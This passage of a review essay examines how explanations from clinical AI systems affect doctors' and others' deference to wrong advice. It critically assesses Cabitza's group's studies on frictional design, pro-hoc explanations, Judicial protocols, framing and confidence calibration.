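Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but it did so only in comparison with the ranked list, not with the plain diagnosis. When the first choice on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63–80% of the time. They adopted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% with the plain diagnosis, depending on whether the short text with it was correct. The reasoning may have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

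Some of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, and in 75% when asked only for a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for this difference. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. That restriction also removed many of the cases where help mattered most.

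### Why the results differ

Expertise probably explains part of the split. A radiologist can check a line of reasoning against the scan, while a lay person reading about an asymmetrical mole has little to check it against. Physicians also did better than medical students on the same skin cases, which fits this explanation, though the measure of deference was flawed. But in the knee study, even subspecialists were less accurate with maps when they judged the case before seeing the AI's answer, so expertise may not be enough.

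The form of the explanation also matters. In both experiments that compared text directly with maps, people deferred to wrong advice more when they had text. The knee study's results with maps seem to contradict this, but Kayser and colleagues showed the X-ray, the suggestion and the explanation together, as in an AI-first protocol, and maps did no visible harm to accuracy in the knee study's AI-first condition either. Maps may be more harmful when someone has already made a diagnosis and is deciding whether to change it, though the only evidence for this is from the knee study.

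Wrong advice is harder to catch when the explanation is accurate. In the chest X-ray study, text explanations were most persuasive when they described the image well but supported the wrong finding. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment never saw that combination with step-by-step reasoning. Whenever GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, its reasoning also contained an error they could notice.

The evidence for the halo effect depends heavily on the task. Spitzer's radiologists accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with faulty step-by-step reasoning, slightly more than the 90.8% they accepted when the reasoning was sound. The students solving puzzles were much more easily dissuaded from a right answer. In a logic puzzle, the explanation offers a rule that students can use to work out a different answer, whereas a radiologist can ignore a poor explanation and still recognise the disease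 on the scan.

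## Can explanations be designed so that people defer less to wrong advice?

Cabitza's group has changed what the system shows the doctor to try to avoid the harm that ordinary explanations can do. Two of its designs give no advice. In small experiments, clinicians did about as well with these designs as unaided, or slightly better. Neither experiment included ordinary advice for comparison, so it's still unclear whether the designs reduce deference.

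### Support that makes the doctor think

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, argue that decision support can be too easy to use, because a doctor who receives a ready answer has less reason to keep interpreting the case. They use the term frictional AI for support that makes the user think, even if that makes it somewhat slower or less comfortable to use. It is meant to limit over-reliance now and loss of skill in the long run.

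A system can add friction by imposing a delay or following the human-first protocol. It might also give no answer when a case is unlike those it was trained on, argue for opposing diagnoses, or show similar past cases and leave the comparison to the doctor.

The idea behind these designs is that ready answers make people over-dependent and erode their skills. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that this is a conjecture that still needs strong evidence, but they want designers to treat it as true until someone disproves it. That precaution could lower accuracy, since human-first readers in the ECG experiment ended up far less accurate than AI-first readers.

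### Similar past cases instead of advice

*Never tell me the odds* tests what the group calls pro-hoc explanations, which replace advice with support for each possible answer. Sixteen orthopaedists each checked 18 spine X-rays for vertebral fractures. After each first diagnosis, the system retrieved three similar X-rays whose correct diagnoses were known. Two matched the orthopaedist's answer and one contradicted it. The orthopaedist then gave a final diagnosis without seeing one from an AI.

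The orthopaedists changed only 16 diagnoses. The table splits these changes between specialists and residents, using the percentages Cabitza and colleagues report for each group.

| Readers | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 10 | 2 | 76% | 81% |
| 6 residents | 1 | 3 | 83% | 81% |
| All 16 | 11 | 5 | 78.8% | 80.9% |

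Errors fell from 61 to 55, or one error avoided for every 48 decisions. The improvement was not significant (p = 0.53). The test used treats the first and final diagnoses as unrelated, although the same people judged the same X-rays. A test on the 16 changed diagnoses gives a p-value of about 0.21, still far from significant. The group estimates that confirming such a small effect would take about 6,000 decisions.

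Specialists made eight fewer errors in 180 decisions with the system, or about one fewer in every 23. Cabitza and colleagues write that it saved them one mistake in every six diagnoses, which the counts don't support. That figure comes from a formula that converts an effect size into a number of decisions.

Residents rated the similar cases as significantly more useful than specialists did (p = 0.010), but the residents' accuracy fell slightly. They started with fewer errors than the specialists but also corrected a smaller share of them, 1 of 18 compared with 10 of 43. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that residents became fixated on their first answers. The choice of cases may have encouraged this, because two of the three were always chosen to match the reader's answer, whether or not it was right.

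Similar past cases can also mislead readers, even without advice. One X-ray was of a fracture that is hard to see on plain X-rays, and the past cases most similar to it had no fracture. Another was of a patient with no fracture, but the most similar past case had one.

The experiment can't show that pro-hoc explanations are better than ordinary advice, because no group received ordinary advice. There was also no group that looked at the X-rays a second time without explanations, so the second look alone might have produced some of the corrections. Participants couldn't defer to wrong advice because they received no advice. Cabitza and colleagues describe the design as carrying little risk of over-reliance, but they infer this from how it works and have not measured the risk. Withholding advice may also give up a benefit as large as the one that human-first novices got from plain advice in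 the ECG study, though they were doing a different task.

### Arguments for both diagnoses

In the group's Judicial protocol, the doctor acts like a judge who hears both sides. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested it in *From Oracular to Judicial*, where eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists read 18 difficult spine X-rays. The clinicians first decided unaided whether each X-ray showed a fracture. They then saw two activation maps, one highlighting evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against, and could revise their diagnosis.

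The researchers first checked whether weighing two explanations made diagnoses worse. In a fuller account of the results, Fregosi (2025) reports in *How to Explain in XAI?* that overall accuracy with the maps was "not inferior" to unaided accuracy, meaning that any drop was smaller than the researchers were willing to tolerate. Experienced clinicians improved significantly (p = 0.045), and Cabitza and colleagues say this gain came in the complex cases. A result so close to the 0.05 threshold is weak evidence when a study examines several subgroups and outcomes. Cabitza and colleagues also report an overall accuracy increase of 0.24, which is probably an effect size, since a gain of 24 percentage points would have been far more striking than non-inferiority.

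Confidence rose significantly in complex cases (p = 0.034), and 57% of participants rated the support as useful. Less experienced clinicians became modestly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that interpreting two explanations may have overloaded them.

Another possibility is that they lacked the knowledge to choose between the maps. In the ECG study, plain advice helped the least experienced readers most, whereas both designs without advice seem to have helped experienced readers more. Advice gives novices an answer they may not have found themselves, while similar cases and rival maps still have to be interpreted, which experts are better equipped to do. If this pattern holds in larger studies, friction would be least useful to inexperienced doctors, who most need help.

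The Judicial protocol also means that the doctor always sees an explanation for a wrong diagnosis, since only one of the two can be right. Fregosi calls these explanations "perorative", meaning that they are built to persuade and need not be factual. Each is meant to expose the other's weaknesses. But Fregosi and Cabitza (2024) concede in *A Frictional Design Approach* that the protocol could still introduce bias if the wrong explanation is more convincing. This would be the white-box paradox again, even though the doctor had also seen a competing explanation.

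Fregosi and Cabitza planned to compare the Judicial protocol directly with ordinary advice, using 30 social media posts that are difficult for hate-speech detectors to classify. Participants would classify each post and then see either arguments for both classifications or a single recommendation, depending on their randomly assigned group. This design could show whether the protocol reduces automation bias, because it records participants' judgments before they see the advice. The 2024 paper describes the plan and has no results.

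*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a medical follow-up that also had no results yet, because the researchers were still collecting data. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and then five with two rival diagnoses. In one version, a single system argues for both diagnoses. In the other, two systems defend one each. The researchers mainly want to know whether participants feel that the decisions are their own. Everyone gets the single recommendation first, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference between the two sets of cases.

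This follow-up is poorly suited to measuring deference because participants don't record a first diagnosis and, in Fregosi's plan, the single recommendation is wrong in only one case out of five. She also predicts that ordinary advice will produce more accurate diagnoses than the Judicial protocol. If she is right, the case for the protocol will depend on whether it reduces serious errors or preserves skill over time.

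### Stressing the cost of ignoring advice

An explanation can also be worded to encourage people to follow the advice. In *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a book chapter catalogued ahead of its publication year, Cabitza (2027) reports an experiment in which 52 obstetric nurses judged 15 clinical scenarios. Some explanations stressed what the nurses stood to gain, some stressed the negative consequences of ignoring the advice, and some were neutral. Both kinds of emphasis led to more accurate diagnoses than neutral wording did. Stressing the negative consequences also greatly increased appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but it often increased automation bias as well.

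These two results can occur together because a measure of appropriate reliance combines responses to right and wrong advice, and the AI is usually right. Suppose nurses disagree with an AI in 80 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 60 of them.

| Invented figures | Neutral wording | Cost wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse accepts correct advice (60 cases) | 30 | 45 |
| Nurse rejects wrong advice (20 cases) | 14 | 10 |
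| Appropriate responses (80 cases) | 44 (55%) | 55 (69%) |
| Nurse gives up a correct judgment | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The cost wording makes these nurses more willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 15 correct decisions and lose four, so appropriate reliance rises even though they now follow half of the wrong advice. As with explanations, the wording helps only if the AI is right often enough.

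Cabitza concludes that strategic wording can improve performance, provided the AI is reliable. However, a warning about the consequences of ignoring advice doesn't help a nurse judge whether the advice is right for this patient, and it sounds just as urgent when the AI is wrong. The wording pushes the nurse toward the AI's answer, which is close to the opposite of friction. If the four lost decisions were missed emergencies, they could easily outweigh 15 corrected minor errors.

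### Telling doctors how far to trust the advice

More recently, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) proposed in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* that the system give advice without trying to justify it medically. They argue that doctors chiefly need information that helps them judge how reliable each piece of advice is. The system might give a confidence score, warn that a case is unlike those it was trained on, or show relevant reference cases. This information would cover both the system's general reliability and the case at hand.

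The proposal addresses a real weakness of ordinary explanations. An accurate description of an X-ray can make a wrong diagnosis more believable, while a low confidence score gives the doctor a reason to check. But the letter only argues for the proposal. The confidence scores are also useful only if they are calibrated, so that advice given with 90% confidence is correct nine times out of ten.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), from Cabitza's group, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The researchers counted a label as calibrated if a right answer had high confidence or a wrong answer had low confidence,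 and as miscalibrated if a right answer had low confidence or a wrong answer had high confidence.

| | Calibrated (8 puzzles) | Miscalibrated (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias score | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias score | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Both biases were worse with miscalibrated labels, but only conservatism bias scored above 1, meaning that people usually kept their own wrong answers when the AI gave the right one with low confidence. They followed wrong advice more often when the AI gave it with high confidence than with low confidence, but even then they usually kept a correct first answer.

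Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels didn't match the quality of the answers. A simpler explanation is that they believed the labels. Trusting high-confidence answers and doubting low-confidence ones would produce the same pattern, even if participants never detected a mismatch. Automation bias can occur only when the advice is wrong, and wrong advice with high confidence is miscalibrated by definition. The automation bias scores for miscalibrated and high-confidence advice are identical, as are those for calibrated and low-confidence advice.

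The 20-point gain probably overstates how much calibrated scores could help in a hospital. In the experiment, a "calibrated" label separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A real system can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong in one of every ten cases where it is 90% confident, but the experiment would class each of those errors as miscalibrated. A system that was 70% confident in every case and right 70% of the time would also be calibrated, but its scores would not help a doctor spot the errors. For that, the scores also need to be clearly lower when the advice is wrong.

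The experiment has other limits. The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Nobody received advice without a label, so the study can't show whether even good labels are better than none. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, and doctors may have more knowledge to help them question advice that is confident but wrong.

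Reference cases also have a mixed record. In the pro-hoc experiment, they appeared without advice and sometimes suggested the wrong answer. Cabitza and Parimbelli would show them with advice, which might make people more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. Similar images seemed to have this effect on lay people in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment. Also showing cases with the rival diagnosis might reduce that risk. Warnings about unfamiliar cases would work only if the system recognised those cases, and a doctor might take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

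Telling users that the confidence scores are unreliable doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment that gave participants this warning. It helped them understand the miscalibration, but they also trusted the AI less and used its advice too little, whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. Their decisions were no better than those of people in an earlier experiment who got no warning.
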